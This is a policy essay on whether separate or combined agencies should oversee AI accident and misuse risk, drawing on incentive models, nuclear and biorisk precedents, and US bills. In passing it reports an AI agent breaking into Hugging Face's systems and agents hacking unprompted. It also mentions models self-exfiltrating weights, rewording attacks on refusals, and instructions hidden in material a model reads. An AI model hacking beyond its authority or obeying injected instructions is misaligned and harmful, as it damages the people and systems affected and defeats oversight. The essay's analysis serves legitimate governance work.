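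Suppose an extra hour of drilling for the test is worth $10, an hour of encouraging curiosity is worth $8, and each added hour of drilling takes half an hour from curiosity. An added hour of drilling then produces a net gain of $6, so the school should offer a smaller bonus than it would if drilling took no time from curiosity. If an hour of encouraging curiosity is instead worth $24, an added hour of drilling produces a net loss of $2, and the school should pay no bonus even if the test measures drilling perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage.

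A fixed wage protects the unmeasured task but weakens motivation for the measured one. An employer can instead split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer dividing many small tasks between two identical workers should assign each task to only one of them. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should get those that are easiest to measure, along with stronger rewards and more work. The employer can then reward easily counted results without drawing effort away from the other tasks.

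Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is the best theoretical support for separate institutions, but it doesn't support dividing them between accidents and misuse. The model separates tasks by how easy they are to measure, and accident risk and misuse risk each include both easy and hard ones. An agency can count the fraudulent accounts it closes and the chatbot errors it corrects, but not the biological attacks or losses of control it prevents. Following the model closely would mean putting everyday fraud and everyday errors in one agency and both kinds of catastrophe in another.

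Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split work. A factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for quality if both depend on how the same person does the job. Doing one task can also make another easier, in which case d is negative and rewarding one leads to more of both. This may be true of some AI testing. An agency that rewarded its staff for finding out whether a model can break into computers would learn something about accidents as well as misuse, since a model needs the same skill to break in unprompted.

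Staff may also care about work that nobody rewards. In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) found that firms have less reason to narrow jobs when moral standards motivate their workers. Balmaceda also found, in contrast to Holmstrom and Milgrom, that the same is true when tasks are closer substitutes. The case for splitting an agency is therefore weaker if its staff joined because they worry about both risks, as many AI specialists do.

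### A hundred inspectors

Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors to divide between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. The protection against each risk equals the square root of the number of inspectors assigned to it, so 4 inspectors provide 2 units of protection and 100 provide 10. Returns diminish in this way because the first few inspectors take the most important cases. If the two risks matter equally, the agency does best by assigning 50 inspectors to each, which provides about 7.1 units per risk and 14.1 in total.

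Now suppose the agency's superiors reward a unit of protection against misuse three times as much as a unit of protection against accidents, perhaps because foiled attacks make the news and prevented accidents don't. The agency will move inspectors to misuse until one more inspector would earn the same reward on either task. If a task already has n inspectors, one more adds roughly 1/(2√n) units of protection, so the rewards are equal when misuse has nine times as many inspectors as accidents. The agency assigns 90 to misuse and 10 to accidents.

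Protection against misuse rises by about a third, but protection against accidents falls by more than half. Total protection falls from 14.1 to 12.6. This can happen even if nobody in the agency dislikes accident work, because staff respond sensibly to what their superiors praise and fund.

Two agencies with 50 inspectors each would restore the 14.1 units of protection, since neither could take the other's staff. But a legislature sets their budgets, and if its members also care three times as much about misuse as about accidents, they will fund 90 inspectors for misuse and 10 for accidents, and separation will change nothing. If misuse really is three times as important, that division is also the right one, because it yields 31.6 weighted units of protection, compared with 28.3 for an even split. Separate budgets therefore help only when the legislature values the two tasks more accurately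 than a single agency's superiors do.

In the United States, several agencies already work on misuse, but none works on loss of control. The president and Congress are responsible for this gap, and they would also set the budget of a new accident agency. Separation therefore might not end the neglect, but it might make it easier to see. An accident agency with 10 inspectors would have its own line in the federal budget and a director who could complain to Congress about its funding. If a single agency assigned 90 inspectors to misuse and 10 to accidents, that split might appear only in an internal staffing plan.

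There is little public evidence that attention to one AI risk crowds out attention to the other. When Britain renamed its institute, AI Now, a research organization critical of the AI industry, saw the institute's partnership with a defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and national security uses. Yet the British institute went on to fund alignment research. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares attention to misuse alone with "ignoring the safety of an airplane and only worrying about who the pilot is". It argues that the American institute should work on both risks, whatever its name, and does not call for a separate accident agency.

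Security can also be the neglected subject. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report for Meta's Llama 2 model and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five. They warn that treating the two as one subject can lead to either being neglected. A word count is weak evidence, since engineers can work on attacks under the heading of safety, and a company's technical report is a poor guide to how a government agency would behave. But the count suggests that a shared label doesn't guarantee equal attention.

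Some members of Congress have applied the same reasoning to economic growth and safety. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, they have considered moving the American testing center out of the Commerce Department, because the department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The alternatives include the departments of Energy, State and War. The Department of War would also expose the center to a competing mission, and work on accident risk might do no better there.

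The reply to the crowding argument is that lawmakers can protect a budget inside one agency. A statute could reserve 50 of the 100 positions for accident work and forbid the director to transfer them, giving the same 14.1 as two agencies. The director would still decide whom to promote, which division got the best lawyers and whose warnings reached the minister. To keep the director from using these decisions to neglect accident work, the law could protect the head of the accident division from dismissal and let that person report directly to the legislature. With these protections, the division would be close to a separate agency that shares a building and a payroll with the other division. The remaining difference is that one director could settle disputes between the two divisions.

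### Sharing knowledge with rivals

The third argument concerns foreign relations. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of Qi's co-authors, studied how the United States decided which nuclear techniques to share with other countries. Officials often found safety techniques easier to share because they revealed less about American defenses. The United States also benefits if a rival's weapons don't go off by mistake.

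Ding's work, applied to AI, suggests that the United States and China might cooperate on preventing loss of control even while they compete over almost everything else. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can break into computers in the other, so each government has an interest in the other's precautions. They could compare ways of monitoring agents without discussing what their intelligence services know about hacking.

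Whether this works may depend on which institution handles the talks. A Chinese developer that described an accident to the American testing center would be giving information to an office that also examines Chinese models for hidden threats. An accident agency with no such duty would be a more credible partner. American security officials might also worry less about what its staff could reveal, because they would not know the security secrets.

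The history of nuclear cooperation also provides a good reply, which is that rivals can share safety knowledge through an institution that also deals with security, as long as it keeps the two streams apart. The IAEA works on both safety and security, and its members include the United States, Russia, China and Iran. It publishes its safety standards in six languages and issues its security guidance in a different series. A separate group of outside experts advises it on each subject.

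The IAEA's record also offers some support for separate institutions. In 2010 its safety experts wrote that it had a wide range of publications on safety but comparatively little guidance on security. Safety work may have crowded out security work for decades. The gap could also reflect governments' reluctance to discuss their defenses with anyone, in which case a separate international security agency would have had the same trouble. By 2023 the two advisory groups were asking for closer ties. In the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, they suggested that a common process for writing standards and guidance would probably be more effective and use fewer resources. They said that countries with separate national authorities should establish dedicated cooperation between them, but did not insist on a merger.

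Governments sometimes shared security knowledge too. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that cooperation after the political opening of the 1970s came to include civil nuclear security as well as safety. China was eager to learn, and the United States was eager to resume a collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. The difference Ding identified is therefore one of degree, and it may depend on how well the two governments get along.

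It may also be smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons. Lin and colleagues describe how attackers can exploit a flaw that causes accidents. For instance, a model that too readily follows instructions in the material it reads may follow harmful ones that an attacker has hidden there. A foreign laboratory could use a frank account of an accident caused by that flaw to protect its own models, but a foreign intelligence service could use the same account to attack American models until the developer fixed the problem. Someone with security expertise would have to check each account before it went abroad. If the accident agency had no such experts, it would need the misuse agency's approval to share anything important.

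## The case for one institution

An accident agency that needs a misuse agency's approval before it can share anything important is not very separate from it. People who favor a single institution expect this kind of dependence to be common. They think two agencies would examine the same models, question the same engineers and recommend many of the same precautions, while neither would cover some other useful precautions.

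### Rules that leave something out

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone who manages AI risk must explicitly cover both safety and security, because people easily overlook a subject that nobody names. Suppose a group of academics campaigns for "AI safety" rules and assumes these will include defenses against attackers. The officials who write the rules usually treat safety and security as separate subjects, so they leave those defenses out, and neither group notices the misunderstanding.

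Supporters of a single institution have a real example in the medical-device rules described earlier, which did not cover hacking until regulators and Congress added it. The example supports their case because Congress left both accidents and hacking with the FDA. The maker of an insulin pump can take one design to one regulator, whether the danger is a faulty sensor or a hacker.

The two kinds of protection also depend on each other. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with a crime, and this works fairly well on people who ask plainly. A determined criminal keeps rewording the request, so someone also has to defend the refusals against attack. Qi and colleagues conclude that security can be a precondition for safety. An agency that knew only about accidents might test a chatbot with ordinary requests, miss this weakness and approve the chatbot.

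Watermarks are hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. They help readers recognize this material when nobody is trying to disguise it, but someone who wants to disguise a text can reword it until the signal disappears. Qi and colleagues warn of a related confusion, in which lawmakers write rules that suit undisguised material and expect them to solve the problem of deliberate disguise too. A reviewer responsible for both problems would be more likely to notice this mistake.

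Preventing accidents sometimes conflicts with preventing misuse. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, so that it learns to resist them, but this can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose adversarial training reduces the share of vandals' doctored road signs that fool a car's vision system from 8 in 10 to 3 in 10, but raises the system's error rate on ordinary signs from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. An accident agency might prohibit the training and a misuse agency might require it. The manufacturer can install only one version, so someone has to compare the two harms and choose.

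Qi and colleagues want both perspectives in every assessment, and they recommend judging a safeguard separately with and without an attacker. They don't say that a single agency must do this. Their argument supports a single institution most strongly for the final decision about a model, because somebody has to make that decision for both risks at once, even if several bodies have run the tests.

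### Accidents in AI-assisted biology

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, provides evidence that the two risks share remedies. It observes that assessments of AI's biological risks have largely focused on people who might use AI to design and release a pathogen, and on ways to stop them. For example, the stated purpose of NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) was to protect those capabilities from misuse.

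Others have also started paying attention to accidents. NTI's *AI x Bio Statement* (2025) warned that AI agents built for research might pursue scientific advances in unexpected ways and unintentionally raise biological risk. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (October 2026) said accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability, at a time when AI is expanding what biologists can do.

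GovAI points out that accidents have long happened in both legitimate laboratories and illicit weapons programs. AI now lets more people attempt advanced biological work and do it faster. If the number of experiments tripled and everyone stayed as careful as before, the expected number of accidents would triple, and newcomers may well be less careful.

This is why GovAI worries about "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and new entrants with no biosafety staff. AI may increase their number by making it easier to work outside large institutions. Separate agencies might overlook them. A misuse agency would have little reason to visit a hobbyist who means no harm, and an accident agency that deals with registered laboratories might not know the hobbyist exists.

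Many of the measures GovAI discusses would help with both risks. Laboratories track dangerous materials and restrict access to them mainly to prevent theft, but this also keeps untrained people away from them. Safety training, containment and near-miss reports are mainly for preventing accidents. They can also expose someone working outside required procedures, whatever their reasons.

GovAI gives priority to four proposals:

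1. People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, or to other controlled tools that pose biological risks, would first need a biosafety certificate or a similar assurance.
2. A central registry would collect incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology and classify them in a consistent way. It would build on existing reporting systems, such as the one for select agents, and take in more participants.
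3. Insurers, grant makers and investors would consider biosafety standards before committing money.
4. Self-driving laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments with little human involvement, would have standards for physical containment and rules on when an experiment must stop for review.

The first proposal uses restricted access, a familiar defense against misuse, to prevent accidents. A hobbyist would have to learn to handle microbes safely before using the model. A would-be attacker would have to deal with a trainer or an inspector, who might notice something odd. The scheme would need people who understand laboratories to issue the certificates and people who understand AI models to check them, so two agencies with narrow mandates would have to run it together.

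Still, GovAI supports shared measures more clearly than it supports a shared institution. It describes biosafety as the foundation of a layered defense and wants governments to keep targeted biosecurity and counterproliferation work for the most catastrophic risks. Its complaint about neglect also suggests that a merged agency could overlook accidents, since the people who assessed AI's biological risks were free to study them but concentrated on misuse.

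### One laboratory and two questions

Biorisk management already addresses accidents and malicious acts together. ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), is a voluntary international standard for organizations that work with, store, transport or dispose of hazardous biological materials. It grew partly out of a 2011 European agreement on laboratory biorisk. The standard defines biorisk by the source of the harm, biological material, and includes harm from unintentional exposure, theft or deliberate release. An organization that follows it has one biorisk committee and one adviser for all of these.

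Suppose a university laboratory keeps tubes of a bird flu virus in a corridor freezer and wants to use them in vaccine research. The laboratory's adviser starts with a biosecurity risk assessment template from WHO (2026). The first question is whether the research or the material is "high-consequence", and the virus qualifies because a release could do great harm. The next step is a new biosafety assessment or a review of the existing one, so assessing the risk of theft leads directly to assessing the risk of accidents.

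To assess accident risk, the adviser asks how the virus could accidentally infect someone or leave the building. The adviser watches a technician carry a rack of tubes from the corridor to the safety cabinet and sees that a collision with a passer-by could break them. To assess misuse risk, the adviser asks who might want a tube and could get one. In this context, ISO 35001 uses "threat" to mean people with the motive, means and opportunity to cause harm. The adviser can only guess at motives but can check opportunities, and finds that students and cleaners walk past the freezer every day and that a former employee's card still opens the outer door.

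The committee then chooses its measures. Moving the freezer inside the laboratory shortens the technician's walk and keeps strangers away from the tubes. An inventory makes it easier to notice a theft and to find a tube left on a bench. Respirators protect only against exposure, while canceling the old card mainly prevents theft.

Deciding what to post on the laboratory door is harder, because firefighters need to know what is in the room, but a detailed sign would also show a thief where to look. The committee could post a general hazard warning and give the fire service a confidential list. Two offices working separately might have ordered the laboratory both to post the details and to hide them.

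Equipment can serve both purposes too. A power failure might stop the fans that keep contaminated air inside and also disable the electronic locks. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) uses one category, "critical systems", for equipment whose failure would significantly increase biorisk, whether the equipment serves a biosafety or a biosecurity function. An engineer can do the same check on a backup generator for either risk.

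Suppose one tube is missing at the next count. Someone may have miscounted, thrown it away or stolen it, and at first nobody knows which. A laboratory with one biorisk office calls that office. A laboratory with separate offices for accidents and misuse would have to guess the cause before the investigation started, and a wrong guess could delay the investigation by a day.

The person investigators find responsible for an incident may not have intended harm. The ISO guidance defines an insider threat as someone who uses authorized access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". This definition covers both a technician who lends a badge to a plausible stranger and one who sells a tube. The two cases need very different treatment afterward, but the investigation begins the same way.

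This is good evidence that one staff can handle both risks in one building, but weaker evidence about governments. A laboratory director already controls the freezer, the budget and the people, while a national regulator oversees organizations that may not want to cooperate. A management standard also describes how to organize the work, so its adoption doesn't prove that accidents or thefts become rarer. ISO has had the standard marked for revision since November 2025.

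Integration also doesn't remove every division. WHO publishes its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* separately from its biosecurity guidance, which it presents as a complement covering one part of biological risk management. Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* reports that the guidance includes a way to distribute regulation, review and monitoring between agencies at the national level. Canada has gone further by having a single regulator for both biosafety and biosecurity.

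### A precaution that neither agency would require

The economic argument for a single institution concerns precautions that reduce both risks a little. For example, a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights would slow down both a thief trying to copy the weights and a model trying to copy itself.

Suppose the limit costs developers $10 million and reduces expected losses by $6 million from accidents and $6 million from misuse. Society gains an expected $2 million on net, so a single agency with both mandates should require the limit.

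Suppose instead that two agencies make the decision, and each compares the whole cost with the benefits in its own field. The accident agency finds $6 million in benefits and $10 million in costs, a net loss of $4 million. The misuse agency gets the same result. Neither requires the limit, although both calculated correctly.

The same thing happens whenever a precaution is worth its cost only if its two benefits are added together. A single agency also needs less precise information, which helps because losses from misuse are especially hard to estimate. If it knows that the limit prevents $6 million in accident losses, it only has to show that the limit prevents more than $4 million in misuse losses, whereas a separate misuse agency would have to show that it prevents more than $10 million.

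Separate agencies can also require too much. Suppose a log of everything an AI agent does costs $10 million and prevents $12 million in losses from accidents and another $12 million in losses from malicious use. Both agencies will require one. If they insist on different formats and inspections, developers may have to pay for two logs when one would serve both purposes. Society then gains $4 million instead of the $14 million it would have gained from a single log.

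A precaution against one risk can make the other worse, as in the earlier disagreement over publishing the details of a flaw. Suppose publication costs $1 million and prevents $6 million in accidents, but also helps attackers do another $7 million in damage. Society loses $2 million overall. An accident agency would still publish, because it would see a gain of $5 million unless someone told it about the attackers.

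### Would a duty to consult be enough?

In all three calculations, each agency ignores the other's field, but a law could require the two agencies to exchange their estimates before deciding about the data limit. They would then find $12 million in benefits and could issue a joint order. Consultation would be worthwhile if it cost less than the $2 million that society stood to gain.

Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, recommends more coordination and integration among the US agencies that oversee biological risk, but does not propose merging them. Batalis compares how an attacker and a scientist who has an accident could each cause biological harm, and finds that both routes involve planning an experiment, acquiring materials and handling them. Different agencies are responsible for different points on these routes, and together they form a fragmented system.

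A duty to consult would have to cover precautions that an agency rejects, at least those with large benefits, as well as rules it plans to issue. Agencies usually consult each other about planned rules, but each agency would have privately rejected the data limit before that stage. Someone would also need the power to settle disagreements between the agencies about an estimate or about who should enforce the order. In a single agency, the director can do this, though the divisions still have to talk to each other.

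Opponents of a merger can also cite the car with the vision system. If two agencies issued incompatible orders, the dispute would be visible, because the manufacturer would complain and a minister or a court would have to explain why ordinary drivers should accept more misread signs in exchange for protection from vandals. In a merged agency, the director might settle the matter quickly and publish only the result, so people who disagreed might never learn that there had been a choice.

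Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring the merged agency to publish a separate estimate of each risk and its reasons for preferring one outcome. This would work well for road signs but less well for a classified estimate of what a foreign intelligence service could do. A separate misuse agency would keep that estimate secret too, and the public debate that supporters of separation hope for can happen only if both agencies can speak publicly.

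The hardest objection to a merger may be that shared precautions do not by themselves require shared management. A solid door slows both fires and burglars, yet cities have separate fire and police departments. If the data limit saved $11 million in each field, either agency would require it on its own. The economic case for a merger depends on how many precautions are like the original example, where the benefit in each field is too small for either agency to act on alone but the combined benefit is large enough to justify the precaution.

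Whether one institution should oversee both risks probably depends on the kind of work. Batalis finds that some safeguards help against both accidents and misuse while others help against only one, and urges policymakers to say which they are trying to prevent. Better methods for tracing a pathogen to its source may deter an attacker who fears getting caught, but they won't prevent a technician's mistake. A merged agency would gain more from overseeing freezers, doors, inventories and data limits, because the same inspector can check them for both risks in one visit.

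## The case for dividing oversight by function instead of intent

An inspector can check a limit on the data leaving a developer's computers without knowing whether a thief or the model itself will try to get past it. People who want to divide oversight by function think much of the work can be done without knowing where the threat will come from. They would have one body promote or fund AI, another set standards, another check whether developers meet them, and another investigate failures. Each would deal with both accident and misuse risk.

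Proponents of dividing oversight by function have two main reasons. Officials who discover harm often don't know whether anyone intended it, so if one agency handled accidents and another handled attacks, they couldn't tell which should act. Conflicts of interest also tend to arise when one office performs several functions. An office that promotes AI has a reason to write lenient standards, and an office that wrote a standard has a reason to overlook its failure, whether the result was an accident or an attack.

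### Harm before intent

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at its systems on July 16, 2026, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agent had done it, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). During those five days, an investigator could reasonably have suspected a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning program. Agencies divided by intent would have had to guess which of them should take the case, like the laboratory offices with the missing tube.

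Banks have a similar problem with AI agents that log in to customers' accounts. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that several American banks have said they cannot tell whether such agents are rogue or working for the customers.

Intent can remain a problem even after investigators find the cause of an incident. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes people criminally liable only if they specifically intended to access a computer without authorization. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in many of this year's incidents, nobody asked the agent to hack anything. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House committee on December 2 that people had still designed the test environments, issued the credentials and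 set the objectives. He said the law can require those people to take reasonable care.

One body could enforce a duty of reasonable care without first establishing a motive. But Chilson wanted agencies to use existing laws more aggressively and did not propose new institutions.

### Setting a standard and applying it

In October the Federation of American Scientists objected to the NSA director both setting the classified benchmark for AI models and applying it, because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Suppose the benchmark measured a model's skill at attacking office networks but not power stations. The officials who had overlooked this would also decide whether the model was dangerous, and independent researchers couldn't point out the gap because the benchmark is classified.

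This somewhat overstates one official's power, since the Treasury and CISA help set the standard, according to IAPS, an AI policy institute. The director must consult CISA's head, among others, before designating a model, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, but an agency that helped write the standard does not provide an outside check. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the NSA is an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. Since it spies on foreign communications, it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

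The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which are run by other organizations. Agreements with their government sponsors restrict these centers' outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The federation concedes that another layer of review takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff.

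The assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already has contracts with them. Even with outside assessment, the standard would still measure only hacking ability.

### Boundaries that developers draw

AI companies combine these functions more completely than the NSA does. Shubhendra Pal Singhal points out in *The Conscience Fallacy*, published in November, that under the companies' frontier safety frameworks, each developer chooses which risks to track, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta itself defines.

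Singhal argues that a model staying within its developer's limits does not show that society accepts the remaining risk. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and proves that its model meets this limit. If the public would tolerate only 1 in a million, the limit is a thousand times too high by the public's standard, and further tests of whether the model meets it won't reveal the disagreement.

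Legislation can reinforce the problem. California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives legal force to thresholds the companies wrote. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined in November, would also make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks, though it would add channels for working with the government and outside researchers.

The argument supports covering both risks in one standard. Singhal notes that engineers in other industries already have guidance on applying safety and security standards together. One method starts with unacceptable losses, such as a release of toxic gas, and works back to the constraints that would prevent them. If one constraint is that a valve must stay closed, for example, engineers have to protect the valve against both corrosion and hackers.

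The case for separating functions is less complete. Singhal accepts that developers' safeguards are necessary and leaves open how well they work. If the problem is that developers decide how much risk the public must bear, a single public regulator could make that decision and check compliance. The EU's AI Office is close to this model. The claim that different bodies must set standards and verify compliance also depends on the Federation of American Scientists' argument.

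### An investigator that cannot punish

The best-known model for a separate investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the probable causes of transportation accidents and issues recommendations that it cannot force anyone to adopt. Its investigators traced the Uber crash described earlier to decisions about the emergency brake. The NTSB also hears appeals when the Federal Aviation Administration or the Coast Guard takes action against a pilot's or mariner's certificate, so it has a role in punishment, but only in reviewing other agencies' decisions.

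On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, held a 33-hour investigative hearing that summer, and finished with a public meeting a year after the crash. Its chair said that inaction by government agencies had contributed to the collision (Versprille, 2026, *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*), which a regulator investigating its own rules would have found harder to say.

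Senator Ed Markey proposed an equivalent for AI in September. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would investigate AI-led hacks, near misses and gaps in federal oversight, without assigning fault or liability. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party.

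AI companies now largely control investigations of their own incidents. Markey's board would end that control for some incidents, but the hacks it reviewed would be those affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure. It might not cover an agent that broke into an ordinary company, or an accident that involved no hacking. The bipartisan bill described in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that the general idea has support in both parties.

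Other bills would keep functions together. One from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, which also writes standards. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, and regulators could limit or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. This would allow a fast response in an emergency, but it could also make companies less candid in their reports.

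### When the investigator finds a crime

Accident investigators sometimes discover that a crash was intentional. Under federal law, the National Transportation Safety Board must give the FBI priority in an investigation if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the circumstances reasonably suggest an intentional criminal act. The board may still continue its own investigation.

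The FBI and the National Transportation Safety Board had worked together less smoothly after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people. The FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or a missile while the board looked for a mechanical cause, and the two agencies clashed over who could interview witnesses. The FBI found no evidence of a crime. In 2000 the board concluded that fuel vapor had exploded in a tank, most likely because of a short circuit.

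An AI board could follow the same procedure. Suppose it is investigating an agent that copied a hospital's patient records, and finds that an employee of the developer removed the agent's restrictions to sell the records. The board would notify the attorney general and preserve the logs. The FBI would pursue the employee, while the board kept investigating why one person could remove the restrictions without anyone noticing.

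Dividing oversight by function postpones the question of intent until investigators have some evidence. But by then the employee's colleagues may have spoken freely to the board, before they knew that prosecutors would take an interest. Congress would have to decide which of their statements the FBI could use.

### Where the American bodies fit

The grid below sorts the main federal bodies by function and risk. It covers frontier AI models but not products such as cars and medical devices, which have their own regulators.

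| Function | Accident risk | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Promote AI | Commerce Department; Super Intelligence Force | Commerce Department; Super Intelligence Force |
| Set standards | Empty for companies' models | Treasury, NSA and CISA, for cyber capabilities |
| Verify | Empty, though CAISSI may test by agreement | NSA, for cyber capabilities; CAISSI, by agreement, for cyber, biological and chemical threats |
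| Investigate failures | Empty | FBI, for crimes |
| Punish or restrict | Federal Trade Commission, if a company deceived customers | Justice Department; Commerce Department, through export controls |

Three of the five cells for accident risk are empty. The cells for misuse also have gaps, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that arrangements similar to the cyber tests could follow for biological, chemical and nuclear threats. The FBI looks for culprits, but no federal body is responsible for explaining publicly what a developer could have done to stop them.

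The Commerce Department promotes the AI industry, tests its models through CAISI, and restricts its exports. A supporter of separate risk agencies would create an accident agency to fill the gaps in current oversight. A supporter of functional division would also want to move some of Commerce's work elsewhere.

Some bills would apply one oversight function to both accidents and misuse. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have NIST and CISA create a voluntary system for collecting reports of both, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*. Another bill would have outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's center look for critical safety incidents at frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If developers chose and paid those auditors, the auditors would lack the financial independence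 that the Federation of American Scientists values in government-funded centers.

### More handovers

Dividing oversight among four agencies instead of two raises the number of boundaries between agencies from one to six. Suppose the investigator learns that the hospital's records leaked because developers often connect test systems to the internet. It must persuade the standards body to write a rule, and the verifiers must then learn to check it. If each step takes two months, the verifiers start checking four months after the investigator understood the problem, and developers may have released new models by then.

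Aviation shows how much the delay can vary. The transportation secretary acted on the NTSB's urgent recommendations immediately. The final report on the collision contained 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026), and many needed action by others. In February the NTSB (2026) complained that a proposed law would leave many of them undone, including one to require collision-warning technology. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that by late July, 18 months after the crash, the board's chair was still urging Congress to end a standoff over competing bills.

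Every additional body also needs experts. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, and an AI board would have to compete with wealthy companies for staff. A shared research center could help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that a government-funded center can recruit from the same pool as industry more easily than an ordinary government office. But if the standards body, the verifier and the investigator all relied on the same center, they might all repeat its mistakes.

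### Investigating an enemy in public

A 33-hour public hearing would be a poor way to investigate a hack, because the hacker may learn from the findings and change tactics. Investigators of aircraft accidents don't have this problem. If an inquiry explains how it identified a foreign intelligence service, that service can avoid the same mistake next time. Witnesses may also have to describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired.

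The United States tried a partial solution in 2021, when an executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious cybersecurity failures and recommend improvements, as DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recounts. In a report published in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented hackers linked to China from breaking into email accounts it hosted for American officials. The board could be frank because its most useful findings concerned Microsoft's mistakes, which it could describe without revealing much about how American intelligence tracked the hackers.

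The same approach could work for AI misuse when the lesson concerns a developer's safeguards. It would work less well when the lesson depends on who the attackers were and what they wanted, because investigators would have to keep that part secret, so outsiders could not check it. DHS, which housed the Cyber Safety Review Board, dismissed the board's members in January 2025, and the board never finished its next major inquiry, into the Chinese-backed group Salt Typhoon. Four senators later asked the department to restore the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

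## Does a body built for one risk overlook the other? The NIH Guidelines and the Biological Weapons Convention

Most of the AI agencies in these proposals don't exist, so nobody can check what they would overlook. Biology has fifty years of evidence from two systems that each deal mainly with one risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American biomedical research, issued guidelines to prevent accidents with genetically altered organisms. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans countries from making weapons out of germs. In 1979 an accident at a secret Soviet biological weapons plant killed dozens of people, and outside scientists needed 15 years to establish what had happened.

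### Asilomar leaves out weapons

American laboratory safety grew out of weapons research. Scientists developing biological weapons for the Army at Camp Detrick in Maryland wrote rules to protect themselves and their neighbors from the germs they studied. *Charting a New Course for Biosafety in a Changing World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how they met colleagues from other Army biological warfare laboratories in April 1955 to compare methods of containment. The meeting became an annual event and later drew civilian biologists. In those years, some of the leading experts on preventing accidental infections worked for the Army's biological weapons program.

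After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the next alarm was over university research. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to delay certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger.

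About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that a few should wait. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, had told them at the start that the meeting would not deal with biological warfare or the genetic alteration of people.

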